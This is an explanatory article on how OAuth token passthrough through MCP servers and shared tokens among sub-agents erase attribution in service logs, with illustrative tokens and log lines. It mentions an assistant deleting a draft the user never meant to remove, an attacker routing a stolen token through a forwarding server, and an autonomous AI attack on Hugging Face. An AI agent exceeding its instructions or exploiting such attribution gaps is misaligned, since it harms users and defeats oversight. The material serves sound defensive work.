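# Token passthrough, multi-hop delegation and the loss of agent attribution

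## What does a service log when an agent calls it with a token?

An AI agent is software in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out through other services, such as a mailbox or a file store. To act for a person, the agent needs that person's permission in a form that a machine can check. This is usually an access token, which the agent presents to a service to show what it may do. The service checks the token, does the work and writes a line in its log. Attribution means using such records later to establish who authorised an action, which program performed it and what path the request took.

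Suppose a company's file store has a log entry for 14:02 that reads "user alice, action delete, file Q3-draft". Alice says she deleted nothing and had only asked an assistant on her desktop to tidy a folder. Both can be true, because the assistant classed the draft as clutter and deleted it using a token that carried Alice's authority, and the file store logged the name from the token. An investigator who has only that entry cannot tell whether Alice deleted the file herself, the assistant decided to delete it, or another program with the same token did.

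### How the token reaches the service

Most such tokens come from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. OAuth has four roles. Alice, who owns the files, is the resource owner, and the assistant is the client. The file store is the resource server, a service that accepts tokens and protects data or functions. The authorization server, which may belong to the file store or to Alice's employer, authenticates Alice, records her consent and issues tokens.

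Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an assistant that fetches a document from a company file store it has never contacted before. The same sequence fits Alice's case:

1. Alice gives her instruction. The assistant has no token yet, so the file store refuses its first request and points it to the authorization server that the store trusts.
2. The assistant sends Alice to that authorization server. With her go the assistant's client ID (the identifier under which the authorization server knows the program), the name of the service it wants to reach and the permissions it wants.
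3. Alice logs in and approves. The authorization server gives the assistant a short-lived code, and the assistant trades the code for a token.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every request. The file store checks it each time.
5. The file store deletes the draft and writes its log entry from whichever fields its developers chose to keep.

Alice approves access once, at the third step. Dissanayaka points out that the agent may then make hundreds of calls, some for actions the person never anticipated. A valid token at 14:02 is therefore good evidence that Alice granted access but weak evidence that she wanted this file deleted.

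### What the token contains

OAuth itself prescribes no format for tokens. Many authorization servers issue them as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed lists of named fields, and the name for such a field is a claim. Bertocci, in *RFC 9068*, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), sets out a common layout. A token for Alice's assistant in that layout would decode to something like this, with short names in place of the full web addresses that real tokens usually carry:

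```
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "example-files",
  "client_id": "desk-assistant",
  "scope": "files.read files.delete",
  "iat": 1791381600,
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "jti": "7f3a0c91"
}
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds since 1970. The authorization server issued this token at 14:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, and it expires an hour later. The fields prove nothing until the file store verifies the authorization server's signature over them. They then establish the following.

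| Claim | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `iss`, issuer | Which authorization server vouches for the other fields | How strongly Alice proved her identity at login |
| `sub`, subject | Whose authority the token carries | Whether that person made this request |
| `aud`, audience | Which service the authorization server issued the token for | Which program is presenting it |
| `client_id` | Which program requested the token | Whether the same program is presenting it |
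| `scope` | Which kinds of action the grant covers | Whether Alice wanted this particular action |
| `exp`, expiry | Until when a service may accept the token | How often programs have used it |
| `jti`, token ID | Which single token this is | Who has held it |

The gap in the `client_id` row matters most for agents. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In *RFC 8693*, the IETF standard for trading one token for another, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe a client presenting such a token as is, with no proof of eligibility beyond the token's contents. If the assistant hands its token to another program, the file store receives the same token from that program, and `client_id` still reads desk-assistant.

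Under Bertocci's rules, the subject claim should identify the user when a user took part in the grant, and the program when it obtained the token on its own account. A log that keeps only the subject therefore mixes people and software in one column, and a reader can tell them apart only by the form of the name. Bertocci also warns that if an authorization server reuses client IDs as subjects and lets programs choose their own client IDs, a malicious program can pick the identifier of a privileged user.

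Some authorization servers issue opaque strings instead of JWTs. A service that receives one can look it up through the authorization server, a procedure called introspection, and get back fields comparable to those in a JWT. Even when the token is a readable JWT, the client, in this case the assistant, must not inspect it, because the authorization server may change the format at any time.

### The programs between Alice and the file store

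So far one program has stood between Alice and her files, but often there are several. Many assistants reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting language models to tools and data. The application Alice uses, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, is the MCP host. The host runs MCP clients, which call tools. Each client talks to exactly one MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "list files" or "delete file". The server may run on Alice's machine or elsewhere.

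The OAuth roles carry over to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose authorization rules treat a protected MCP server as a resource server and the MCP client as an OAuth client. Those rules are optional and apply to connections over HTTP. A server that runs locally and exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, and those may include a long-lived key that does not identify Alice.

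The rules also govern only the connection between the MCP client and the MCP server. An MCP server often holds no files and has to call the file store's own programming interface, or API. The MCP server is the resource server on the first call but the client on this second one. MCP had not fully standardised how the server authenticates on the second call, and developers often wrote their own solutions, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login and identity standards. One of the simplest solutions is token passthrough, in which the MCP server forwards the token it received, unchanged.

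An assistant may also split the work before it calls any tool. The agent that divides the task is the orchestrator, and each agent that receives a part is a sub-agent. If Alice's assistant works this way, her request goes from the orchestrator to a clean-up sub-agent, then through an MCP client to an MCP server, and then to the file store. Each step from one component to the next is a hop.

Downstream here means further from the user, in the direction the request travels. The downstream service is the one that finally carries out the request, in this case the file store. The term needs defining because sources differ on the direction. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the service behind the MCP server a "downstream API", while Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* and Dissanayaka use "upstream APIs" for the same thing.

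The evidence each party holds also depends on its distance from the user. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the host keeps the full conversation, and servers receive only the context they need. If Alice's words, "tidy this folder", were kept, they are in the host's records. The file store has a record of the deletion and the token, but nothing that links either to an instruction.

### Three questions for one log entry

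The subject and issuer claims together identify who authorised the deletion. Both are needed because two authorization servers may each have an "alice". The scope shows what kind of access Alice granted. However, to stop services from pooling data about a person, Bertocci advises authorization servers to give the same user unrelated subject values at different services, and where necessary a fresh value in every token. The log entry then holds a random-looking string that only the authorization server's records link to Alice.

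It is harder to establish which program performed the deletion. The natural field to check is the client ID. Bertocci makes it compulsory in every JWT access token, so a file store that accepts these tokens always has a program's identifier to log. How useful that identifier is depends on how the program got it. One method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets any program register itself and receive an ID. South objects that open registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. In a newer method, the client ID is the address of a document that describes the program. According to Dissanayaka, this identifies the client but doesn't authenticate it as a specific agent instance. Two copies of the same assistant on different computers can therefore share an ID, as can an orchestrator and its sub-agent.

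MCP has a second source for the program's name. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should identify themselves in the `clientInfo` field of every request. An honest assistant's entry would help an investigator, but the sender fills in the field and the protocol does not verify it, so a hostile program could write anything there. The Model Context Protocol base specification describes the field as intended for display, logging and debugging, and advises against relying on it for security decisions. The field is part of the messages between MCP client and MCP server, so the file store receives it only if the MCP server passes it on.

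An ordinary token has no field for the path a request took. The token in the example names one user, one program and one destination, and would look the same whether the request made one hop or five. The token ID can show that two log entries came from the same token, which narrows a search, but it does not show the order in which components handled the request. The MCP base specification reserves places for trace context, a set of identifiers for following one request through many systems. If every component copies the trace identifier forward and logs it, someone with access to all the logs can reconstruct the route. However, trace context is optional and meant for debugging. If a component drops or rewrites the identifier, the logs no longer link the whole route, but the token remains valid.

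Many services seem to keep only the answer to the first question. South writes that services today often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own action, and calls the result a black hole for accountability. This is the judgement of identity specialists, and South gives no count of services or comparison of their log formats. The standards help explain the outcome. Bertocci's compulsory checks for an incoming token cover its type, issuer, audience, signature and expiry, so a file store can accept the token correctly without ever reading the client ID.

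### Impersonation and delegation

RFC 8693 (Jones et al.) distinguishes impersonation from delegation by whether the token's recipient, here the file store, can identify the program as separate from the user. A program that impersonates a user has all of the user's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from" the user there, so the recipient is, for all practical purposes, dealing with the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the recipient can tell that it is acting as the user's representative.

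Impersonation in this sense need not be an attack. An authorization server can limit it to certain actions, a few minutes or a single use. That server may have a record that an assistant holds the token, but the downstream service does not.

For delegation, the token has to describe two parties. Jones and colleagues define an actor claim, `act`, for the second one. A delegation token for Alice's case would keep her as the subject and add the sub-agent:

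```
"sub": "alice",
"act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
```

The authorization server decides whether to issue such a token, based on its policy. South recommends the approach for agents so that the credential contains separate identifiers for the user and the agent.

The ordinary token shown earlier falls between impersonation and delegation. It has no actor claim, but its client ID identifies a second party, so a service that logs the client ID keeps a trace of the assistant. A service that logs only the subject loses that trace. It would also lose an actor claim, so its log would show impersonation even when the token expressed delegation. Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to identify, because they click through pages in a session that Alice has already opened and have no OAuth client ID of their own. South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from hers.

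For the deletion at 14:02, the difference comes down to two possible log entries:

```
14:02 delete Q3-draft sub=alice
14:02 delete Q3-draft sub=alice act=cleanup-agent client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91
```

Neither entry shows whether "tidy this folder" covered the draft. An investigator reading the second entry would at least know that an agent made the call and to ask for the assistant's record of the conversation.

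## What does the log lose when the user's token is forwarded unchanged?

The smallest chain in which a program can forward a user's token consists of Alice, her assistant, one MCP server and the file store. The MCP server, files-mcp, offers a "delete file" tool and calls the file store to carry out the deletion. For that call, it can forward the token it received with the assistant's request or obtain another. The file store deletes Alice's draft in both cases, but the two designs leave different records of who deleted it. The names, addresses and log lines below are illustrative.

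### One token for both hops

With token passthrough, the assistant starts from the token shown earlier, with subject alice, audience example-files, client ID desk-assistant and token ID 7f3a0c91. It attaches this token to its request to the MCP server:

```
POST /mcp                      to files-mcp, from 203.0.113.20
Authorization: Bearer (token 7f3a0c91)
User-Agent: desk-assistant/3.1
tools/call delete_file Q3-draft
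```

The server treats the token as a string to pass on and never decodes it, so its log entry has neither a user nor a client ID:

```
14:02:07 delete_file Q3-draft ip=203.0.113.20 ua=desk-assistant/3.1
```

It then copies the token into a request of its own:

```
DELETE /files/Q3-draft         to example-files, from 198.51.100.7
Authorization: Bearer (token 7f3a0c91)
User-Agent: files-mcp/1.4
```

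The file store verifies the signature, finds its own name in the audience, checks the expiry time and the scope, and deletes the draft. Its log entry reads:

```
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
```

The subject, client ID and token ID in that entry come from the signed token. None of them identifies files-mcp, which made the call. The only traces of files-mcp are the source address and the user-agent string, a label that a program supplies to identify itself.

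The entry is fairly full, but some real services record as much detail. Microsoft lists the user's ID, the token's unique ID, the time it was issued and the user agent among the logged fields for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to its cloud services. Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, published a sample Graph entry that also includes an application ID, a source address and the scopes. More logging would not have helped here, because the token has no field for the program that forwards it.

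### A separate token for the second hop

In the other design, the assistant's token has files-mcp as its audience. The MCP server checks this and then asks the authorization server for a second token. Ena Infrastructure's *Ena OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange Profile for Chaining Identity and Authorization* (2025), a draft set of rules for services that call one another, describes a procedure that fits Alice's case:

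1. The MCP server sends the assistant's token to the authorization server and specifies the service it wants to call, example-files.
2. In the same request it proves that it is files-mcp, for example with a statement signed by its own key.
3. The authorization server validates the old token. It also checks that files-mcp may exchange tokens, that example-files is a registered destination and that Alice's original consent covers the requested scope.
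4. It issues a new token with Alice still as the subject and the file store as the audience. Any claims about how and when she logged in carry over.

The MCP server has had to read the assistant's token, so it can now log the user and the client. The two entries become:

```
files-mcp:      14:02:07 delete_file Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=91b6e4d2 ip=203.0.113.20 ua=desk-assistant/3.1
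example-files:  14:02:08 delete Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=files-mcp jti=c25e1b08 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
```

Field by field, the two designs compare as follows.

| Field | Passthrough, both hops | Separate tokens, first hop | Separate tokens, second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | alice | alice | alice |
| `aud` | example-files | files-mcp | example-files |
| `client_id` | desk-assistant | desk-assistant | files-mcp |
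| `scope` | files.read files.delete | files.read files.delete | files.delete |
| `iat` | 14:00:00 | 14:00:00 | 14:02:07 |
| `jti` | 7f3a0c91 | 91b6e4d2 | c25e1b08 |
| Source address | 203.0.113.20, then 198.51.100.7 | 203.0.113.20 | 198.51.100.7 |
| User agent | desk-assistant/3.1, then files-mcp/1.4 | desk-assistant/3.1 | files-mcp/1.4 |

The main gain is that the client ID the file store receives now identifies the program that called it. The authorization server included that ID only after the program had authenticated. The second token's narrower scope is a smaller gain, because files-mcp can delete with that token but can't read Alice's other files with it.

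However, without an actor claim in the second token, the file store's entry names files-mcp instead of desk-assistant. An investigator then has to go through the operator of files-mcp to trace a request to the assistant. The authorization server handled both tokens, so its records can link their IDs if it keeps them. Ena Infrastructure recommends adding an actor claim to the second token, with files-mcp as the current actor and the assistant nested inside it.

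The link between the two tokens can be weaker when the file store belongs to another company. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the token for the second call comes from the authorization server of the service behind the MCP server. If files-mcp gets that token by sending Alice to that authorization server to log in, the authorization server never receives the assistant's token. Only files-mcp's records can then connect the two tokens.

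### When the file store accepts a forwarded token

Services should often reject a forwarded token. Under Bertocci's rules for JWT access tokens, a service must reject any token whose audience does not include it. If a token has one audience, and the MCP server and the file store both apply the rule, one of them will reject it. Passthrough therefore works only if one of three conditions holds.

1. The file store does not check the audience. The authorization server issued the token for files-mcp, which accepts it correctly and forwards it. The file store sees a good signature and a known user and goes no further. Even then the request may fail on scope, since Ena Infrastructure notes that the second service may require different permissions from the first.
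2. The authorization server issued the token for the file store, and the MCP server does not check it. This is the case in the worked example. The file store applies every rule correctly and cannot tell from the token that another program stood in between.
3. The token names both services. Each can check the audience and accept the token.

The remedy differs in each case. In the first, the file store's developers can stop the practice by adding the check. In the second, they already have the check and depend on whoever runs files-mcp to stop it. In the third, an audience check does not help at either service, and the authorization server decides whether to issue such a broad token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, is the IETF standard that lets a client specify the service it wants a token for. It warns that any service named in such a token can use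 it to access the others, and it calls for a high degree of trust between the parties. Ena Infrastructure describes a variant in which a deployment treats all the services in a chain as one entity with a single audience value.

Tokens can also lack a narrow audience by default. When a request doesn't specify a destination, Campbell and colleagues allow the authorization server to process it for no particular service or to use a preset value. A company that uses one preset value for all its internal services creates the third condition, even if nobody intended it.

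All three conditions also assume a bearer token. Some deployments use Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the client signs a fresh proof for each request with a private key. Ena Infrastructure explains that the MCP server can't reuse the assistant's proof at the file store, because the proof works only once and only for the exact address of the original request.

The Model Context Protocol security guidance defines token passthrough as a server accepting tokens without validating that they were issued to it, and then passing them on. This definition covers the second condition but not the first and third, where the server properly validates a token issued to it and then forwards it. The protocol's authorization rules forbid forwarding the received token in those cases too. The log at the file store is equally incomplete in all three.

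*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists both audience mismatches and tokens forwarded upstream without proper verification among its token-validation faults. In one example, from a public code repository, a mismatched audience claim made validation fail and stopped the request. That kind of mismatch shows up the first time someone tries the tool. Forwarding the token lets the request succeed, so a developer who tests only whether the file disappears has no reason to look further.

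### Which program the client ID identifies

In the passthrough entry, `client_id=desk-assistant` correctly identifies the client that obtained the token, but an investigator could easily misread it as identifying the party that made the call. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed extension to OAuth, uses the client ID to identify a registration at the authorization server and a separate actor claim to identify the party exercising the user's authority.

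Logs in use follow the narrower meaning. The corresponding field in Microsoft Graph's activity logs is AppId. According to WithSecure Labs' *Basic Logging and Attack Detection in Microsoft Graph*, it shows the client ID used to request the token that the caller presented. If the assistant requested a Graph token and an MCP server forwarded it, AppId would still identify the assistant. Ena Infrastructure says that forwarding tokens this way "breaks traceability".

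Suppose the assistant asked to delete "Q3-draft-copy", but a bug in files-mcp shortened the name to "Q3-draft". The file store's log would lead an investigator to the assistant's developers, who would find no request to delete "Q3-draft" in their records. Nothing in the signed fields would show that a third party was involved.

The gap also makes it harder to contain the damage. If the file store's operator blocks the client ID desk-assistant, the assistant stops working everywhere, including where it calls the file store directly, while the faulty server, files-mcp, keeps using tokens from its other clients. With separate tokens, the authorization server can stop issuing them to files-mcp, and the assistant keeps its access by other routes.

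The client ID in the file store's entry above shows that some program took part, but it identifies the wrong one, which can be worse for an investigator than identifying none. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) write that an agent's action with a person's credential is "indistinguishable, in every downstream log" from the person's own. That is too strong for this entry, though it holds for a log that keeps only the subject, and for an agent that uses Alice's password. The paper describes a design by their company, Aurite AI, and does not measure logs.

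### Source address and user agent

The file store's entry contains two traces of files-mcp, the address 198.51.100.7 and the user agent `files-mcp/1.4`. If desk-assistant normally calls from office addresses with its own user agent, a call with its client ID but a different address and user agent suggests that another program holds the token. WithSecure Labs recommends much the same comparison for Graph logs, looking for queries from outside the organisation and user agents that look wrong for the expected application. If the same token ID appears from two addresses within a minute, either the client has moved between networks or more than one program is using the token.

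Neither trace proves which program called. The caller writes the user-agent string, and Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit*, the reference for its audit log format, warns that the string is not authenticated. Files-mcp could copy the assistant's string along with the token, and a proxy that forwards all headers would do this without any intent to deceive. Even an accurate string may not identify the program. Google Cloud's example, `google-api-python-client/1.4.0`, identifies a library that many programs can use.

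The address is harder to fake but often ambiguous, because it belongs to a machine or network that several programs may share. If files-mcp runs on Alice's laptop, its calls come from the same address as her browser's. If it runs at a cloud provider, the address may belong to a gateway that serves many customers. Google Cloud replaces the address with "gce-internal-ip" in the log when the call comes from one of its virtual machines that has no external address and is outside the organisation and project that own the data.

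An unfamiliar address can also be normal. Microsoft's *Detailed activity properties in the audit log* explains that, for some services, the logged address may belong to a trusted application calling on the user's behalf, such as the web version of Office, rather than to the user's device. An investigator who knows this will hesitate to treat the address in Alice's entry as a sign of anything wrong. With separate tokens, the address and user agent would be the same and add just as little certainty, but the entry would also include an authenticated client ID.

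### Two incomplete records

The Model Context Protocol guidance describes two failures of the audit trail, one at each end of the second hop. First, the MCP server cannot identify its clients or tell them apart when they call with tokens issued for the service behind it. If Alice also uses a report generator that calls files-mcp in the same minute as the assistant, the server receives two tokens it cannot interpret, and any names in `clientInfo` are unverified.

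If the token is a readable JWT, files-mcp could still verify the signature and read the client ID, even though it is not the intended recipient. The guidance says only that the token "may be opaque" to the server. It is opaque when the authorization server encrypts it for the file store, which Campbell and colleagues mention as one reason to declare a token's destination in advance. Losing the client's identity affects live controls as well as the log. For instance, a server cannot enforce a limit of 100 deletions an hour per client if it does not know which client is calling.

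The second failure is in the file store's entry. According to the guidance, requests may "appear to come from a different source with a different identity" when the MCP server is forwarding the token. In Alice's case, the request appears to come from desk-assistant with the identity alice.

The guidance claims only that the two failures make investigation "more difficult". An investigator with both logs can match the entries by file name and time, which is probably enough for one deletion at a quiet moment. This stops working when several clients open the same popular document within a second. If files-mcp decoded the token and logged its ID, the entries would match exactly, but a server that does this already has most of the code it needs to check the token's audience. The investigator also needs the cooperation of whoever runs files-mcp, and nothing in the file store's signed fields shows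 that such an operator exists. The guidance's argument is based on how tokens work, and it cites no incident in which a missing link of this kind made an investigation fail.

### A stolen token sent through the server

The guidance also describes a case where the missing information protects an attacker. Someone with a stolen token can use an MCP server that forwards tokens unchecked as a proxy to steal data. Tokens can leak from the client's storage or from a server that caches or logs them.

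Suppose an attacker at 192.0.2.66 has Alice's token 7f3a0c91, which permits reading as well as deleting. The attacker can call the file store directly or send the same request through files-mcp. The file store would log one of these two lines:

```
direct:         14:31:10 read payroll sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91 ip=192.0.2.66 ua=curl/8.9
via files-mcp:  14:31:10 read payroll sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
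```

The log entry for the direct call shows an address that nobody at the company recognises and the user agent of a command-line tool. The entry for the call through files-mcp has the same client ID, token ID, address and user agent as the deletion at 14:02, so a monitoring rule that accepts traffic from files-mcp will accept this call too. A call through files-mcp may also succeed where a direct call would fail, for instance if the file store accepts connections only from company servers. The files-mcp log still records the attacker's address, with a file name but no user.

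An audience check at the MCP server blocks this route. The stolen token has example-files as its audience, so files-mcp would refuse it and the attacker would have to call the file store directly. The check does not help if the attacker steals a token issued for files-mcp. The server would accept that token, exchange it for a second one and call the file store, which would log `sub=alice client_id=files-mcp`. That entry identifies the calling program correctly but still attributes the attacker's request to Alice.

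According to the Model Context Protocol specification, requests with stolen tokens appear legitimate to the services that receive them, and authorization servers should keep tokens short-lived. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, a study of a single system, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) found that an audit log keyed on presented credentials attributed actions to whoever the credential named, and they consider this a property of most production audit logs. With separate tokens, files-mcp can at least record Alice's name, the assistant's client ID and the attacker's address in one entry, and someone who knows the assistant's usual addresses could notice the mismatch.

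## What happens when several agents share the token, and can their actions be told apart afterwards?

Suppose Alice's desk-assistant now works as an orchestrator and gives parts of the tidying to three sub-agents. Scan-agent lists the files that nobody has opened for months, dedupe-agent looks for duplicates, and cleanup-agent removes leftovers. All three use the assistant's one access token, 7f3a0c91, either because they share the assistant's MCP client or because the assistant copied the token into their settings. Every call goes to files-mcp, which forwards the token to the file store as before. The log lines and numbers in this example are again illustrative.

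The file store's entries have the same identity fields whichever agent made the call:

```
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft  sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
14:02:31 read   invoices  sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
14:02:31 delete old-logo  sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
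```

When the assistant worked alone, an investigator who knew about files-mcp could trace an entry back to one agent. Now four agents share the client ID desk-assistant, so the ID alone doesn't show which of them acted.

### Six possible origins for each entry

Six parties could have originated any of these calls. Alice could have pressed a delete button in the assistant's window, the orchestrator or any of the three sub-agents could have decided on the call, and files-mcp, which holds the token, could have made the call on its own. If an investigator has no reason to favour one of the six, the uncertainty is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per entry, which would take two or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions to resolve. For ten entries, there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible combinations of origins, or about 26 bits of uncertainty.

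This is an upper bound for the six known parties, and other evidence can lower it. If files-mcp's log has an incoming request for each of the ten entries, and the investigator trusts that log, the investigator can rule out files-mcp, which leaves 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 assignments. If only cleanup-agent has a delete tool, each deletion came from cleanup-agent or from Alice's button. If a strong suspicion gives one party a 90% chance of being the origin of an entry, and the other five share the rest equally, the uncertainty about that entry falls from 2.6 bits to about 0.7.

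The bound also holds only if the investigator knows every holder of the token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes "shadow agents", scripts and assistants that the organisation never registered but that call tools with shared keys or a person's permissions. If Alice once pasted her token into such a script, the script is a seventh candidate that no one has listed.

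Knowing where a request started is not enough to determine the route it took. Suppose the three sub-agents may hand work to one another, but none handles the same piece twice. A request that starts with the orchestrator can reach files-mcp by 16 routes: one directly, three through a single sub-agent, six through two and six through all three. The file store records the same entry for all 16.

### What else changes in a longer chain

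Sub-agents can work at the same time, so log entries no longer follow the order of the instructions. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, treats the record of such a task as a tree, with the orchestrator at the root and a branch for each piece of work it hands out. Sorting the events into one list by time would discard the branches. An investigator could see that the orchestrator instructed two sub-agents and that a deletion followed, but not which instruction led to it.

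Instructions also change as agents pass them on. Alice typed "tidy this folder", and the orchestrator told cleanup-agent to "remove leftover drafts". Cleanup-agent never received Alice's words, so even a perfect record of its work would show only that it followed the orchestrator's instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which an orchestrator summarises the task and gives a sub-agent only part of it. In Besanson's design, the orchestrator therefore attaches each sub-agent's full record rather than a summary, with the sub-agent's name on every action.

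Sub-agents may be short-lived. Cleanup-agent might run for only forty seconds, and the deletion would still be in effect after it exits. If the assistant kept the sub-agent's name only in memory, the name is lost too.

Different organisations may run different parts of the chain. For instance, a software vendor could operate files-mcp and a cloud provider the file store. Surapani and colleagues note that a service may trust the platform that calls it without being told which person is behind the call. The organisations must also decide how much of the chain to disclose to each other, since it can reveal private details about users.

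Evidence was divided in this way in a real attack in 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify the vendor responsible.

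Chocron and colleagues consider existing methods sufficient for individual incidents. Investigators can combine platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal requests. But each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can reconstruct them. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers leave evidence scattered in the same way.

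Finally, the logs may be kept for different lengths of time. Suppose the file store keeps its entries for a year and files-mcp keeps its entries for thirty days, while the assistant deletes its records when Alice closes the conversation. If Alice notices the missing draft after six weeks, only the file store's entry is left, and the investigator again has six candidates.

### The attribution gap

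Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that a service can authenticate but nobody can trace to a task that a person authorised. The path from the final action back to the person can be lost even when every component in the chain has a valid identity.

This can happen without a shared token. Suppose cleanup-agent logs in to files-mcp under its own name, and files-mcp logs in to the file store under its own name. The file store records a call from files-mcp, and files-mcp records a call from cleanup-agent. Both records are correct, but if nobody recorded that the orchestrator started cleanup-agent in response to Alice's request, an investigator can't trace the call back beyond cleanup-agent. When all the agents share one token, the investigator also can't identify the caller at each hop.

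The review attributes the gap to three problems:

- **Correlation.** Agents work at the same time in different systems, and their logs use different formats.
- **Context.** The task and the limits that the person approved have to reach the final action, but agents along the way may drop or summarise them.
- **Time.** All the logs in between must still exist, agree with each other and be searchable when someone investigates.

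Any one of these can break the audit trail. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because it has a valid credential and passes every formal check. That is reasonable for monitoring, since an unauthenticated request usually triggers a refusal or an alert and an authenticated one triggers neither.

It is hard to say how common the gap is. The review cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments cannot do this. The figure does not support so strong a conclusion, because the survey counted organisations, not deployments, and an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten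 environments would still be outside the 28%.

### Joining three logs

An investigator with the logs from every component can try to rebuild the path, because the orchestrator's trace, the files-mcp log and the file store's log share some identifiers. Suppose that, unlike in the one-server example, files-mcp reads and logs the token ID and the orchestrator records every instruction it gives. The investigator then has four keys for matching entries.

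| Key | Logs it connects | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID, which the MCP client assigns to each request | Orchestrator's trace and files-mcp | Files-mcp does not pass it to the file store |
| Trace ID, which marks everything done for one task | Orchestrator's trace and files-mcp | All the sub-agents on the task have the same one |
| Token ID | Files-mcp and file store | All the sub-agents using the token have the same one |
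| Time | All three | Clocks differ, and several calls can fall in the same second |

For the deletion of Q3-draft, the investigator finds these lines:

```
orchestrator   14:01:50.100 trace=4be1 step=1 user: "tidy this folder"
orchestrator   14:01:56.200 trace=4be1 step=4 parent=1 to cleanup-agent: "remove leftover drafts"
cleanup-agent  14:02:07.310 trace=4be1 step=9 parent=4 req=31 delete_file Q3-draft
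files-mcp      14:02:07.350 trace=4be1 req=31 delete_file Q3-draft jti=7f3a0c91
example-files  14:02:08.020 delete Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91
```

The investigator works backwards from the file store:

1. The file store's entry gives a file name, a token ID and a time.
2. In the files-mcp log, only one request in the preceding seconds has that token ID and asks to delete that file. It is request 31.
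3. Request 31 in trace 4be1 appears once in the orchestrator's trace, under cleanup-agent.
4. The parent numbers lead from that call to the instruction "remove leftover drafts", and from there to "tidy this folder".

This call can be traced to cleanup-agent, and the orchestrator was the first to mention drafts. Cleanup-agent did what the orchestrator told it to do, so anyone fixing the assistant should look at how the orchestrator divides tasks.

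The second step is weaker than the others because the two logs share no identifier for the individual call. The investigator matched them by elimination, which worked because there was only one candidate.

A minute later there are two. The file store keeps old versions of each file, and a delete call removes the newest version that is left. Dedupe-agent and cleanup-agent both decide to delete the newest version of a file called "budget":

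```
dedupe-agent   14:03:11.900 trace=4be1 step=14 parent=3 req=44 delete_file budget
cleanup-agent  14:03:11.900 trace=4be1 step=15 parent=4 req=45 delete_file budget
files-mcp      14:03:11.940 trace=4be1 req=44 delete_file budget jti=7f3a0c91 ok
files-mcp      14:03:11.940 trace=4be1 req=45 delete_file budget jti=7f3a0c91 ok
example-files  14:03:12.500 delete budget version=8 sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91
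example-files  14:03:12.500 delete budget version=7 sub=alice client_id=desk-assistant jti=7f3a0c91
```

Version 8 was a duplicate that Alice did not need, but version 7 was her only good copy, and she wants to know which sub-agent's call removed it. Request 44 may have removed version 8 and request 45 version 7, or the other way round. All the evidence fits both possibilities, because the two calls have the same file name, trace ID, token ID and time.

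More precise clocks would not necessarily make it possible to identify the correct match. If files-mcp handles requests in parallel, request 45 can leave before request 44, and the network can deliver them in either order. The number of possible matches also grows quickly with the number of identical calls, from 2 for two calls to 6 for three and 120 for five.

If the other eight of the ten entries resolve as the Q3-draft entry did, the join still reduces the possible assignments from 60,466,176 to two. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what an agent system must record for later audits, defines attribution completeness as the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. Here it would be 8 out of 10.

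The paper also gives a simple proof that more logging of the same kind would not help with the last two. If answering a question requires a certain field, and none of the relevant records includes it, the question is undecidable however many events the system logs. Here, the file store's log lacks an identifier for the individual call. Files-mcp could forward the request ID in a header, which the file store would then have to log. A different token for each sub-agent would also separate the two entries, and some designs, discussed later, record the whole delegation chain inside the token.

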